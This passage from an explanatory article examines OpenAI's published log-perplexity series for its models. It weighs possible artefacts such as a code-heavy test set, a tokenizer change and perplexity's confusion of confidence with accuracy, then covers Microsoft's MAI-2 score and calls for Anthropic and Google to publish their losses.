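Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but said it was possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

A small dataset is unlikely to produce a fall this large by chance. OpenAI gave every model the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. A bigger danger is that one company's code may not be representative. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for non-specialists, explains that perplexity generally falls as the training data become more similar to the test data. OpenAI could have lowered its losses by training on more code, or on code written in a similar style, without improving its models as much at anything else.

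Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. He chose it because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge pretraining. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 546 kinds of English text and code rather than assume that perplexity on one kind carried over to others. If a second OpenAI series, on ordinary prose, showed the same break in early 2026, a change in the amount of code would be a much less likely explanation.

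A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may also have distorted the early part of the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the plot corrects for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the total loss. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and real progress after GPT-4 could look like a flat line. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, as long as OpenAI used the newer tokenizer on both sides of the break.

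The business news site PYMNTS set Pachocki's proposal against a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A likely source is Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, which came out months before OpenAI's post and so was not a reply to it. They show that log-perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. For a question with two possible answers, a model with accuracy a and constant confidence c has this loss:

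−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but 97% confident has a higher loss, 0.55, despite being more accurate, because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a Transformer of a common type copies some very long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with an average loss close to zero. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, their losses converged, while the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. Average loss has the same weakness as a measure for code, since one wrong character can break a program but hardly change the average. These results are a good reason not to choose between two models on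 a small difference in loss. They are a weaker reason to dismiss a fall of 0.15 across a series of models, especially one that came with new results in mathematics.

### Microsoft's model and the missing series

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the set, and MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer, so the two developers' scores are directly comparable.

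MAI-2 is 0.059 behind OpenAI's 0.76 model. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, that is a lag of four and a half months, but at the earlier rate it would be almost three years. The loss also doesn't measure relative efficiency, because Microsoft could have used less compute than OpenAI or several times as much. Microsoft is also OpenAI's long-standing partner and has had rights to its technology, so MAI-2's loss is poor evidence of how quickly Google or Anthropic could catch up independently.

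Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. For other developers he suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 nats, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 nats. Both have a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.29 bits per byte, although the second model's average loss per token is 25% higher. Developers would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

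As of 30 November, Microsoft was the only company Mowshowitz could name that had followed OpenAI in publishing its losses. He called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He thought securities law might make this difficult for Anthropic until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period. He argued that even losses on each company's own test set would be useful, because the changes within one family of models matter most at first. A series of these losses from Anthropic or Google could show whether pretraining also sped up there in 2026, or only at OpenAI.
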